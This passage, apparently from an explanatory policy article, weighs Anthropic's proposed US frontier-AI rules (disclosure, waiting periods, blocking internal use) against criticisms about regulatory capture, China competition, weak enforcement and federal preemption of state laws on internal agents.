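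The charge of capture is only partly convincing. The plan would apply to frontier companies and exempt smaller ones, so Anthropic would have to comply from the first day and Argil would not. The wait would also hold back whichever lab had the strongest new model, often Anthropic. But a growing company would face the rules just as it became a serious competitor, and by then Anthropic would have years of practice following them.

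The worry about officials is harder to answer. A regulator that can block internal use can stop a company's research before the public knows it exists, so people would find it hard to tell a sensible decision from a political one.

An earlier Anthropic proposal dealt with this by involving a court. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, explained the leaked draft bill in a post that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The Department of Commerce would use an independent evaluator's assessment to support a request that a federal judge block a model with dangerous abilities and inadequate safeguards. Requiring a judge's approval makes abuse less likely, but a court case could take longer than the few weeks a lab needs to put a new agent to work.

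Trump objects that strict rules could slow the United States down and let China catch up, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei responds that blocking shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and cutting off its remote access to data centres, would give American labs time to be careful. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Xi Jinping dismissed Amodei's first call for a slowdown in September as a "Cold War playbook".

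The China objection applies much more to the waiting period and the power to block models than to disclosure. A confidential report to a regulator takes some staff time, but it doesn't stop any experiments.

Other critics think the plan is too weak. thezvi doubts that anyone could write requirements for a risk report that a reluctant company would find hard to game, and worries that tests and audits may have no consequences. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, argues that slowing down is not enough and the law should ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei opposes a ban or a pause because he believes labs can build AI safely and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

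### Where Congress stands

The Trump administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. InfoCom mentions a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei welcomed while warning that a single company backing out could endanger the public.

The proposals before Congress differ widely. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has the gap for internal use that Kwon and Casper found. Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently. Anthropic based its leaked draft on another proposal, the Frontier Act. thezvi judged the draft stronger than the Frontier Act in some ways and weaker in others. Because the draft would have overridden so much state law, thezvi did not think it was clearly better than passing nothing.

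*Страх от загуба на контрол*, a Bulgarian news report, notes that Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. Bills not passed by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Of the American laws discussed here, only California's and New York's explicitly mention internal agents, so what happens to state law matters a great deal for oversight of them. Cimino argued that common federal standards make sense for disclosing tests and reporting incidents, provided the federal law is very strong. Amodei's November plan would let states go further than the federal government in most areas. If Congress instead overrode the state laws with a bill that took effect only when a lab released a model, labs would have to tell officials less about the agents they keep than they do now.
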